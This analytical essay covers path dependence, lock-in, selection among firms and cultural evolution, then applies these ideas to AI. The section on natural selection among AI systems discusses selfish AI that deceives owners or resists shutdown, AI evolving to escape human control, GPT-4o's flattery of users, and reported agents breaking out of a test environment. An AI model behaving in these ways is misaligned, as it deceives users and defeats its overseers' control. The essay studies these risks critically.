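Suppose a power company planning a coal-fired plant can choose among dozens of mines. Once it has built the plant beside one of them, that mine's owner can raise the price, because coal from other mines would have to be transported to the plant. The owner is vulnerable too if it has dug a new shaft to supply the plant. Williamson called this change from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation". He expected companies to prepare for it by signing a long contract or merging. The economist Paul Joskow later studied American coal contracts and found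 that they lasted longer where the two sides had made investments of this kind.

The relationship then continues under any competent managers, because either company would lose money by leaving. It may also continue after a cheaper mine opens elsewhere. Williamson counted this as a failure only if someone could describe a better, feasible arrangement that was worth the cost of switching. This test became central to the dispute over typewriter keyboards.

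Williamson and North disagree about what an institution's persistence implies. In Williamson's account, institutions exist because they save costs, so a long-lived one is probably useful. He relied on competition to remove wasteful arrangements, which is more plausible for coal contracts than for constitutions. North argued that institutions exist because they suited whoever wrote them, in which case their age isn't evidence that they are useful.

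### Two technologies and a line of adopters

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that an inferior arrangement can win even when nobody has special power and everyone chooses sensibly. He developed his model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the best-known version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

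Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, pick whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience.

Suppose people choose in turn between two technologies, A and B. Each person's favourite is worth 10 points to them and the other is worth 5, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its value. The first person picks their favourite. If seven people have adopted A and four have adopted B, someone who prefers B would get 10 + 8 = 18 points from B but 5 + 14 = 19 from A, and so picks A. That makes A still more attractive to the next person. Once either technology leads by three adopters, everyone who arrives afterwards chooses it.

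| A's lead over B | People who prefer A pick | People who prefer B pick | Chance that A takes the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | A | A | Certain |
| 2 | A | B | 5 in 6 |
| 1 | A | B | 4 in 6 |
| 0 | A | B | 3 in 6 |
| −1 | A | B | 2 in 6 |
| −2 | A | B | 1 in 6 |
| −3 or less | B | B | None |

Before lock-in, each new adopter raises or lowers one technology's lead by one with equal probability. Lock-in occurs after nine adopters on average. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take over, but not which one.

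The process is agent-agnostic only after lock-in. A's chance of winning is two in three if the first person to arrive prefers A, and one in three if that person prefers B. By the time the hundredth person arrives, the chance that the market has not locked in is less than one in a million, so their preference almost certainly makes no difference.

In this version of the model, each adopter who arrives while the market is open moves A's chance by one sixth, so the first has no more influence than the others. Early choices matter more in a related model, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one white, the colour of the first draw changes the expected final share of red by a third, while the colour of the hundredth changes it by about 1 percentage point.

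Lock-in also has limits, which depend on the size of the lead. An enthusiast who values B at 20 points more than A will hold out until A is more than ten ahead. To win over an ordinary B-preferring adopter, a government needs to offer only a little over 1 point when A leads by three, but over 95 points when A leads by fifty. Each adoption widens the range of people who could join the process without changing its outcome. Critch did not specify that range for the production web, but here we can calculate it.

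The result depends on increasing returns. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power does, for example, when the best dam sites run out. If each earlier adopter subtracts 2 points instead of adding 2, people switch to whichever technology is behind, and the market ends up split about evenly regardless of who came first. This control loop works like a thermostat, correcting disturbances from the start. With increasing returns, feedback magnifies disturbances until lock-in and overrides them afterwards.

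### Why rational people might pick the worse one

Arthur also gave an example in which everyone has the same preferences. The first adopter gets 10 points from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and would be the better choice for everyone once more than thirty people had adopted it. Each newcomer compares the two as they stand and picks A, so B never improves.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that people are not so short-sighted. If everyone knows the payoffs and expects a large market, they can all choose B from the beginning, and nobody will regret it. Someone who owns B can also pay the first adopters to take it and recover the money later, as a landowner might by offering low rents to the first firms in a new business district. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* argues that a bad lock-in can happen only if somebody knows that B is better and yet fails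 to profit from that knowledge.

However, knowledge alone is not enough to prevent lock-in. If everyone expects everyone else to choose A, then A is the best response even for people who have read the whole table. Ownership is a better solution where it exists, because a company that owns a video format can subsidise it. A convention such as driving on the left has no owner who could do the same.

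The history of video recorders supports Liebowitz and Margolis, because a two-year lead did not lock the market in and the winner was better at something buyers wanted. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975, and its rival VHS did not appear in the United States until 1977. VHS had a larger cassette and could record for four hours, compared with Betamax's two, and within months it was outselling Betamax there.

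### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous case of supposed lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David brought into economics. According to David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard in the late 1860s and early 1870s to stop the typebars from jamming. (Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Do Keyboards Have the QWERTY Layout* reports on other researchers who trace the layout to the needs of telegraph operators.) Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals soon offered other layouts. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY too, although their machines could not jam in this way.

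David gave three reasons. First, a typewriter is more useful when typists know its layout, and a layout is more worth learning when offices have machines that use it. Second, this made any one system cheaper to use as it spread. Third, touch-typists could not easily learn another layout, whereas manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

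He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His main evidence for calling it wrong was the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that retraining a typist on it paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no good evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their argument for the magazine Reason, describes a Navy study in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak improved by 75 per cent, while 18 given further training on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent. But the experimenters compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group and the averages of the first four and last four for the QWERTY group, which reduced the QWERTY group's measured gain. August Dvorak, the keyboard's inventor,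 was the Navy's leading expert on such studies at the time, and by one account he ran this one himself.

In a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them more practice alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster.

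This refutes the ten-day claim, but Dvorak may still have some advantage. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, whose results favour David and Arthur, Kay (2011) notes that studies Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cited put Dvorak 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent ahead. Suppose the true figure is 5 per cent and retraining takes 100 hours. A typist would need another 2,000 hours of typing to recover that time, which is about a year of full-time work, or more than five years at an hour a day. Most people who already know QWERTY would be sensible to keep it, even if they would choose Dvorak for a child who had never typed and would never need to use someone else's keyboard.

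Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three claims that often go under the name of path dependence, the idea that earlier events constrain later choices:

- An early choice lasts, but does no harm.
- It turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- It is a mistake that people could have avoided, or could still correct at a profit.

They accept that the first two are common, and David needs the third to say that the market failed. The keyboard doesn't establish it.

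But their own evidence supports the first claim. To show that QWERTY had faced real competition, they found newspaper reports of fast typing on other machines, including an 1889 demonstration in which a typist on a rival Caligraph typed 142 words a minute for five minutes. If the rival layouts were about as good, quality does not explain why QWERTY won, and an early lead is the obvious alternative explanation. David's account of how the keyboard lasted is therefore much better supported than his claim that it was the wrong one.

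Experiments have not found much harmful lock-in either. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for it in laboratory markets in 2009 and found no case of participants staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). However, laboratory participants don't have years of practice that would be wasted if they switched products.

Nuclear power is a more serious candidate. Most of the world's power reactors cool their fuel with ordinary "light" water, a design that Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, says is reputed to be inferior. He attributes its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted and developed it early for submarines. One powerful customer, with needs quite unlike those of an electricity company, seems to have determined which design everyone used later.

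### One future or several

In Critch and Russell's version, the production web has increasing returns because automated companies prefer to deal with one another. But by Arthur's logic, the same preference should hold back the first few companies to automate, which have almost no automated companies to trade with. A theorist of lock-in would therefore expect at least two possible futures, one in which software runs most companies and another in which people do. They would also expect a period in which particular decisions, such as a law requiring a human signature on large contracts, could determine which future occurs. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) likewise uses path dependence to argue that AI futures branch, whereas all four of Critch's stories end the same way.

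In Arthur's model, one outcome can also become nearly certain if enough adopters prefer the same option. If two thirds prefer A, its chance of winning rises from one in two to eight in nine. If lock-in also requires a lead of ten instead of three, which gives luck more time to even out, the chance is over 99.9 per cent. Critch's prediction makes sense in this model if competition leads most companies to prefer automation even before their partners have automated. Researchers could try to measure this, for example by checking whether companies that deal mainly with human-run firms still profit from replacing their managers.

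If there is an open period, it may be hard to recognise. Few people in 1880 could have known that the owners of 5,000 typewriters were helping to choose the keyboard layout for the next century. Arthur suggested that governments might pay to explore promising technologies that are falling behind, before the leader is too far ahead to catch. Officials would have to do this before anyone knew which technology was best, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that they would choose better than the market.

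How many futures are possible also depends on how finely a theorist describes them. In Arthur's model, it is uncertain whether A or B will win, but the old technology disappears either way because he assumes that everyone has to replace it. American offices might have adopted a different keyboard if a few early buyers had chosen differently, but they would almost certainly still have stopped writing letters by hand. Similarly, early choices about AI could determine which companies or designs prevail without affecting whether people keep control of AI.

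## Evolutionary accounts of firms: selection without foresight

In Arthur's model, people choose which technology to adopt, but evolutionary economists describe industries that change even though no firm chooses anything new. Firms whose habits happen to suit the market make money and grow, the others shrink or close, and eventually most of the industry has the profitable habits. This selection gives competition a second way of acting as a control loop. Marx's manufacturer sees a cheaper rival and reacts, but under selection a manufacturer who never noticed the rival can still go out of business.

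### Travellers from Chicago

The American economist Armen Alchian made this argument during a dispute over whether businesspeople behave as textbooks assume. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces the dispute to a 1939 study by Robert Hall and Charles Hitch. They found that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production, instead of comparing the cost and revenue of each extra unit as the textbooks assumed.

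In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists could do without the textbook assumption that firms maximise profits. An owner facing an uncertain future cannot maximise profits, because each action has many possible results, and these overlap with the possible results of other actions. But a firm that makes a profit survives, whatever its reasoning, and one that keeps making losses disappears. To survive, a firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors, who may all be lazy or confused.

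Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though the travellers don't know and none of them changes course. If the petrol stations were moved to another road, the traffic would appear there instead.

He applies the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Even if they are all telling the truth, the average firm will come to employ fewer workers per machine, because firms that already relied more on machines now have lower costs and are more likely to survive. An economy could therefore automate without any manager deciding to automate.

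The outcome does not depend on the travellers' motives, but someone has to try the right road or they all run out of petrol. Alchian therefore included deliberate behaviour in his account. Firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and sometimes they copy it badly and stumble on an improvement. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

He also warned against reading too much into survival. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are tied again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If players passed the game on to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore little evidence of good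 management unless one knows how many companies started out.

### Friedman's defence of profit maximisation

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, which Alchian had set aside. He argued that a firm may act from habit or by chance, but it will prosper and expand if it behaves as a well-informed profit-maximiser would, and lose resources if it doesn't. Economists can therefore treat firms as if they maximised profits. Friedman compared this to predicting how leaves are arranged on a tree by supposing that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as possible.

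This goes further than Alchian's argument allows. Selection can pick only from what firms have tried, so the survivors may be far from the best possible. Alchian compared a firm that improves by trial and error to a near-sighted grasshopper, which can climb to the top of one rock without reaching the top of the pile.

The economist Sidney Winter raised another difficulty in 1964. Friedman's argument requires firms to keep doing whatever made them grow. A firm that picks the most profitable price by chance will have more money next year, but if it then picks a price by chance again, the extra money does nothing to spread the successful behaviour.

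### Two kinds of firm

An example shows how selection works. Suppose every firm in an industry earns 10 per cent a year on its capital. Thrifty firms reinvest 80 per cent of their profits, so they grow by 8 per cent a year. Generous firms reinvest 30 per cent and pay the rest to shareholders, so they grow by 3 per cent a year. Thrifty firms start with a tenth of the industry's capital, and no firm changes its policy.

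| Year | Thrifty firms' share of capital | Share of all profits reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% |
| 25 | 27% | 43% |
| 50 | 54% | 57% |
| 75 | 80% | 70% |
| 100 | 93% | 76% |

The ratio of thrifty firms' capital to generous firms' capital grows by a factor of 1.08/1.03, or a little under 5 per cent, each year, and thrifty firms overtake generous ones in the forty-seventh year. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that managers had become more ambitious.

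Thrifty firms outgrow the others because they put more of their returns into growth, though their shareholders may not want this. They are not more efficient, since both kinds of firm earn the same return. This selection happens without any firm failing or reproducing. Biologists have generally assumed that natural selection requires reproduction, but *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to show that selection can occur without it.

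The example requires firms to differ, since if they all reinvested 30 per cent there would be nothing to select. It also requires their policies to last. If every firm drew a new policy at random each decade, with a one in ten chance of being thrifty, the thrifty share would rise to about 15 per cent by the end of each decade and then drop back to 10. Finally, growth rates must differ enough for the thrifty share to rise substantially before conditions change. If new tax rules swapped the two growth rates after twenty years, the thrifty share would reach only 22 per cent before falling back to 10 over the next twenty.

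### Routines and inertia

Winter and Richard Nelson argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that firms operate through routines, repeated ways of doing things that last even as an organisation's members change. An airline has routines for scheduling crews and for deciding when to buy aircraft, and no single employee could write all of them down. In their account, firms that earn a satisfactory return keep their routines, while the others search for better ones, usually by making small changes or copying a competitor. Profitable firms then expand, so their routines cover more of the industry.

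The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman thought learning mattered less. From 1977 they argued that organisations rarely change their core features fast enough to keep up with their surroundings, so industries change mainly because new organisations replace old ones. An established company has money tied up in its plant, managers who will defend their departments, and customers and lenders who expect it to be reliable. In 1984 Hannan and Freeman added that selection itself produces this inertia, because reliable organisations are more likely to survive, and they become reliable by doing the same things repeatedly. On this view, change in the newspaper industry depends far more on which newspapers exist than on who runs them.

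Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested part of this theory on Finnish newspapers published between 1771 and 1963. A newspaper that changed its content or how often it appeared became more likely to close, though the added risk faded with time. The finding fits the theory, but a newspaper in trouble is also more likely to try something new, so decline may have caused some of the changes.

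### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's analogy in 1952. She argued that animals do not try to differ from their parents, whereas businesspeople deliberately pursue profits, and that a theory of the firm that leaves this out discards its main explanation. Businesspeople can also try to adapt the market to themselves. For example, if Alchian's travellers had money and knew about the petrol, some of them would pay for a station on the road they were already on.

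Penrose also had a political worry about biological analogies. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, quotes her complaint that they surround the growth of firms with "an aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability". Penrose cited the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who had defended big business as the survival of the fittest and compared it to growing a perfect rose by sacrificing the early buds.

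Her objection is strongest for large firms. A corner shop has to accept its customers and the law as they are, but a company that can buy its rivals or help to draft regulations has some control over the conditions it must survive. Its survival is then poor evidence that it would have lasted under conditions it had not shaped. But Alchian never denied that businesspeople plan. He claimed only that the results of their plans, not the plans themselves, determine which firms last, and that remains true when the plans are clever. Penrose later softened her position, and in the 1990s she praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics.

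### How strong selection is

Firms in the same line of business differ widely in productivity. If selection were quick and strict, the laggards would have gone and the remaining firms would be about equally productive. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reviews the evidence. Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of more than five to one in China and India. These gaps tend to persist from year to year.

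Some of this comes from how economists measure productivity. They usually work from sales, so a plant that can charge more looks more productive. But selection acts on profit, which depends on demand as well as efficiency. When Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated demand from efficiency in 2008, they found that demand mattered more for which plants survived.

Selection is stronger where customers can easily switch suppliers. Syverson showed this with ready-mixed concrete, which hardens too soon to travel far, so each area has its own market. In areas with denser construction, builders had more plants to choose from. The least productive plants there were more productive than their counterparts elsewhere, and the gap between the best and worst plants was narrower.

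Economists can also work out how much of an industry's productivity growth comes from replacement. Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan attributed about a quarter of productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987 to new plants replacing closed ones, and about half to plants improving what they already did. In American retailing in the 1990s, replacement accounted for nearly all the growth in output per worker. The retail result is much closer to Hannan and Freeman's account, but many of the new shops belonged to national chains, and managers at headquarters had planned them. Replacement among shops was therefore partly the result of chains doing what Penrose said firms do.

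An economy where such gaps last for years has a weak control loop, at least for differences of this size. The speed of selection depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If automated firms gained 50 per cent on the rest each year, instead of 5 per cent as in the example, their share of the industry's capital would rise from a tenth to a majority in less than six years.

### Natural selection among AI systems

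In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety applies this reasoning to AI systems themselves. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require biology, and neither does the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's average changes. AI systems vary because companies adapt them to different jobs. They resemble their predecessors because developers copy old systems or reuse their designs and data. Some spread faster because users prefer them.

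Hendrycks expects selfish AI systems to spread fastest. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law and another tells its system only to avoid getting caught. The second system has all of the first one's options and more, so it will tend to get better results, and other companies will copy it. A system may also spread because it appears useful, even if it isn't.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information to the detriment of others, with or without intent. He counts many cases in which a system takes over a person's job, so a Victorian spinning machine would also qualify. Competition may well spread labour-saving AI, as Marx would have expected, but this is not evidence that the systems will lie to their owners or resist being switched off.

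In the main reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Meeting the conditions therefore leaves open which traits will spread. That depends on who controls reproduction, and at present developers decide which models to train, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

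They are less convincing when they argue that selection weakens because AI companies borrow so freely from one another. Borrowing makes a model's ancestry less clear, but in Alchian's account successful practices spread through imitation, and a profitable but dangerous technique would spread faster if every company could copy it.

Alchian's argument also applies to the breeders. If obedience makes a system less useful, a developer who insists on it may lose customers to one who does not. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines they do not trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But air crashes are conspicuous and harm the airline's own customers, whereas the buyer of an AI system may see only that it works, and any harm may fall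 on someone else.

### Whether breeders can keep control

The dispute resumed in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI". Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains that they too distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They are more worried than Boudry that a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem one.

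*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons why evolving AI systems may escape human control. First, unless control over reproduction is perfect, it selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Second, farmers bred animals for traits that left them easy to control, while developers are breeding AI for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and get away. The comparison with bacteria assumes a lot, because bacteria were already reproducing on their own before anyone tried to stop them. The point about intelligence doesn't depend on that comparison, and it identifies a real difference between AI systems and livestock.

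Boudry replied in the same journal that the danger was further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry thought. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and may miss failures that are rare but catastrophic. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a badly bred dog can hurt only a limited number of people.

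Boudry also argues that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is too strong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively, and the company traced the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' approval of some answers had shaped the next version, which is the kind of feedback loop Boudry says is missing. OpenAI still acted as a breeder, since it noticed the flattery and reversed the update. But flattery is easy to notice, and a trait that appeared once in a million conversations would be much harder to breed out.

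Both sides want to keep self-replicating agents from being let loose. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves, but they accept that this ability did not evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five things before deployment:

- whether a system can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
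- whether it can alter them
- whether something, such as a benchmark score or revenue, favours some versions over others
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as cloud computers

This is a better test than asking whether Lewontin's conditions hold, since almost any product on the market satisfies those. An ordinary chatbot fails the first check, but an agent that rewrites its own instructions and keeps them for its next task already passes two. A commenter on Boudry's essay raised a harder case, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had reached outside resources, but for natural selection to take over, they would also have had to leave behind altered copies that kept running and competed with one another.

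## Cultural evolution: practices that spread whatever people intend

Selection among firms works mainly through growth and closure, but a practice can also spread because people copy it from one another, as apprentices do from masters and students from professors. Researchers who study cultural evolution look at how this copying changes a population over time. They measure a practice's success by how many people adopt it, so a successful practice may not benefit the people who use it.

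### Two systems of inheritance

In 1981 the population geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman set out the mathematics of cultural evolution. Their two main concepts, as *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* explains, were cultural selection, in which some practices attract more followers than others, and cultural drift, in which practices spread or disappear by chance. A practice that can survive the loss of any one user can still disappear if the few people who understand it die together. This happened to an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland in the 1820s, when an epidemic killed the people who knew how to build kayaks and make bows. The survivors needed both but went without until other Inuit arrived in the 1860s and taught them.

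Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson let genes and culture evolve together in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), which Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman had not done, as Rogers (1988) points out in *Does biology constrain culture*. In Boyd and Richerson's approach, dual-inheritance theory, people inherit genes from their parents and culture from anyone they learn from, and the two systems affect each other. The usual example is milk, which most adult humans cannot digest well. Among peoples who kept cattle, however, a gene that lets adults digest milk became common within a few thousand years, which in turn made keeping cattle more worthwhile.

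Dual-inheritance theorists describe several forces that change a culture:

- In biased copying, learners prefer some practices to others. They may like the practice itself, follow the majority, or imitate someone successful.
- In guided variation, people alter what they have learned, usually by trial and error, and pass on the altered version.
- In natural selection on cultural variants, a practice affects whether its users survive or reach positions from which they can influence others.
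- In selection between groups, groups with certain practices grow or absorb their neighbours, while others break up.

Guided variation requires people to want something and work towards it, but natural selection can spread a practice that its users have never thought about.

Boyd and Richerson suggested that this might be why families became smaller. Someone who spends her twenties studying tends to have fewer children, but she is more likely to become a teacher or manager and influence young people other than her own children. The habit of having small families can then spread even though people who adopt it leave fewer descendants. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) treats this as only a candidate explanation.

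Selection between groups could favour restraint, because a group whose members cooperate may outlast one whose members don't. But it is too slow to stop a harmful practice that takes over within decades. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups had broken up, and concluded that a practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

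### Separating selection from deliberate change

In the early 1970s the American scientist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. For a cultural practice, it reads:

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is the trait, measured for each person in the older generation.
- w is a person's cultural fitness, meaning the number of learners he or she influences, and w̄ is its average.
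- Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from the older generation to the younger.
- cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of w × z minus the product of their two averages. It measures selection, and it is negative if people with less of the trait influence more learners.
- Δz is the difference between a teacher's trait and that of his or her learners. E(w Δz) is the average of w × Δz across the teachers, and measures change during transmission.

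Suppose four senior doctors differ in how long they spend with each patient. The fastest see the most patients, so their hospitals give them the most trainees. Every trainee thinks consultations are too short and deliberately takes a minute longer than their teacher.

| Doctor | Minutes per patient (z) | Trainees (w) | Minutes each trainee takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 17 |
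| C | 12 | 2 | 13 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 14 | 2 | 13.5 |

The average of w × z is 25 and the product of the averages is 28, so the selection term is −3. The transmission term is +2, because each doctor has two trainees on average and each trainee takes a minute longer than their teacher. The two terms sum to −1, and dividing by the average of two trainees gives −0.5, so the average consultation becomes half a minute shorter even though every trainee is slower than their teacher.

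Selection alone would have cut the average by 1.5 minutes, but the trainees' efforts added one minute back. Each trainee would have had to add 1.5 minutes to stop the trend. That threshold measures how agent-agnostic the process is, since the average falls with any group of trainees who add less. An analyst of Critch's production web could do the same calculation for the share of decisions that firms leave to software.

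However, the equation's division between selection and transmission doesn't quite match the division between accident and intention. If a hospital manager sends trainees to Doctor D to speed up the service, the selection term includes a deliberate policy. Trainees can also change what they learned without meaning to, for example because they are tired. The equation also doesn't predict what happens next, and the manager may allocate next year's trainees differently. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that it is true by definition and only describes a change between two generations.

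A trend alone is poor evidence of selection. Nettle shows this with three simulations of 1,000 singers, each of whom learns from five singers in the previous generation. In the first, learners prefer teachers with simple songs. In the second, they choose teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they prefer teachers with complicated songs but forget so much that their own songs are simpler. Over 20 generations, songs become simpler at almost the same rate in all three. Someone who saw only the songs could not tell whether selection had caused the trend, played no part in it or worked against it.

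Selection can also fail because too few learners master a practice. Suppose users of a rare practice attract 10 per cent more learners than everyone else, but one learner in ten never masters it. Each generation of users is then 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times the size of the last, so the practice slowly dies out despite its advantage.

The equation is also hard to apply when people influence each other. If two colleagues argue over a theory and each revises it in response to the other, neither is simply the teacher or the learner. Nettle argues that cultural fitness has no clear value in such cases. The equation therefore suits trades with identifiable teachers better than it suits politics or moral opinion, where people influence one another throughout their lives.

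### Better wheels without better understanding

Boyd and Richerson think copying can also produce good designs that nobody fully understands. On their account, people developed bows and kayaks by keeping many small improvements, often without knowing why they worked.

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues published a test of this idea. Students in Lille, arranged in 14 chains of five, tried to speed up a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of the wheel's four spokes carried a weight with 12 possible positions, giving 20,736 arrangements. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain then saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more for faster wheels, and part of each student's pay depended on how well the next one did.

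The wheels' average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. Each student also predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth about 4.5, so scores did not improve as the wheels did.

In another 14 chains, students also passed on a short written theory, but their wheels were no faster. A wheel spins more easily with its weights near the hub, but it gets a better start with some weight high up and to one side. The best arrangements balance the two effects. Most theories mentioned only one effect or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one effect tried a narrower range of wheels and understood the other effect less well than students who inherited no theory.

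The anthropologist Olivier Morin praised the experiment but told Scientific American (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*) that people with an imperfect understanding still understand something. The students had avoided arrangements that would obviously slow the wheel down. Derex and his colleagues accept that such intuitions helped the wheel improve faster.

Later versions of the experiment gave more mixed results. A team in Lyon concluded that the students' ability to reason about physical objects did matter. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheels again became faster, and scores on the prediction test were again not clearly related to speed. But the written theories improved over the first four generations, and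 people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

This is a good objection to the claim that the students learned nothing, but it does not show that understanding made the wheels faster. Every Gothenburg chain passed on written theories, so there were no chains without them for comparison. Each participant could improve the previous one's text, so the theories and the wheels might both have improved without better theories causing faster wheels.

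All the students wanted a faster wheel and saw its exact speed after every attempt, whatever they understood about how it worked. A chain of students who wanted the slowest wheel would presumably have produced one. The experiment therefore supports agent-agnosticism about what people know, but not about what they want.

Copying without understanding also works best while conditions stay the same. Bitter manioc is poisonous unless people prepare it properly, and many who do so can't explain why each step matters. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often can't adapt a technique to new materials or tasks unless they know why it works.

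### Honest scientists and worse science

In the wheel experiment, the practice that spread was the one the students wanted. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulated the opposite case, in which honest scientists end up with research methods none of them would have chosen.

Their model contains 100 laboratories, each with a fixed level of effort between 1 and 100. Effort means care in avoiding false results, and it slows a laboratory down. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and a laboratory that tests a true one detects it 80 per cent of the time. Journals accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The model's formulas give these results for a laboratory that tests only new hypotheses.

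| Effort | Studies in 1,000 rounds | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

All the laboratories begin with an effort level of 75. After each round, the program picks ten at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks ten again, and the one with the best publication record starts a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with an occasional small change. No laboratory cheats or alters its own methods. But careless laboratories publish more and so start more of the new ones, and average effort falls until almost every laboratory is careless.

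Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, in which laboratories repeat earlier studies. If a published result failed to replicate, the laboratory responsible lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Most careless laboratories were eventually caught, but a few escaped by luck and had the best records of all. Because the top laboratories in the model start the new ones, these few were enough to keep effort falling.

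In a 2023 correction, Smaldino and McElreath reported a programming error in the runs in which replication rates could evolve, and said their conclusions still held. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an independent attempt to rebuild the model.

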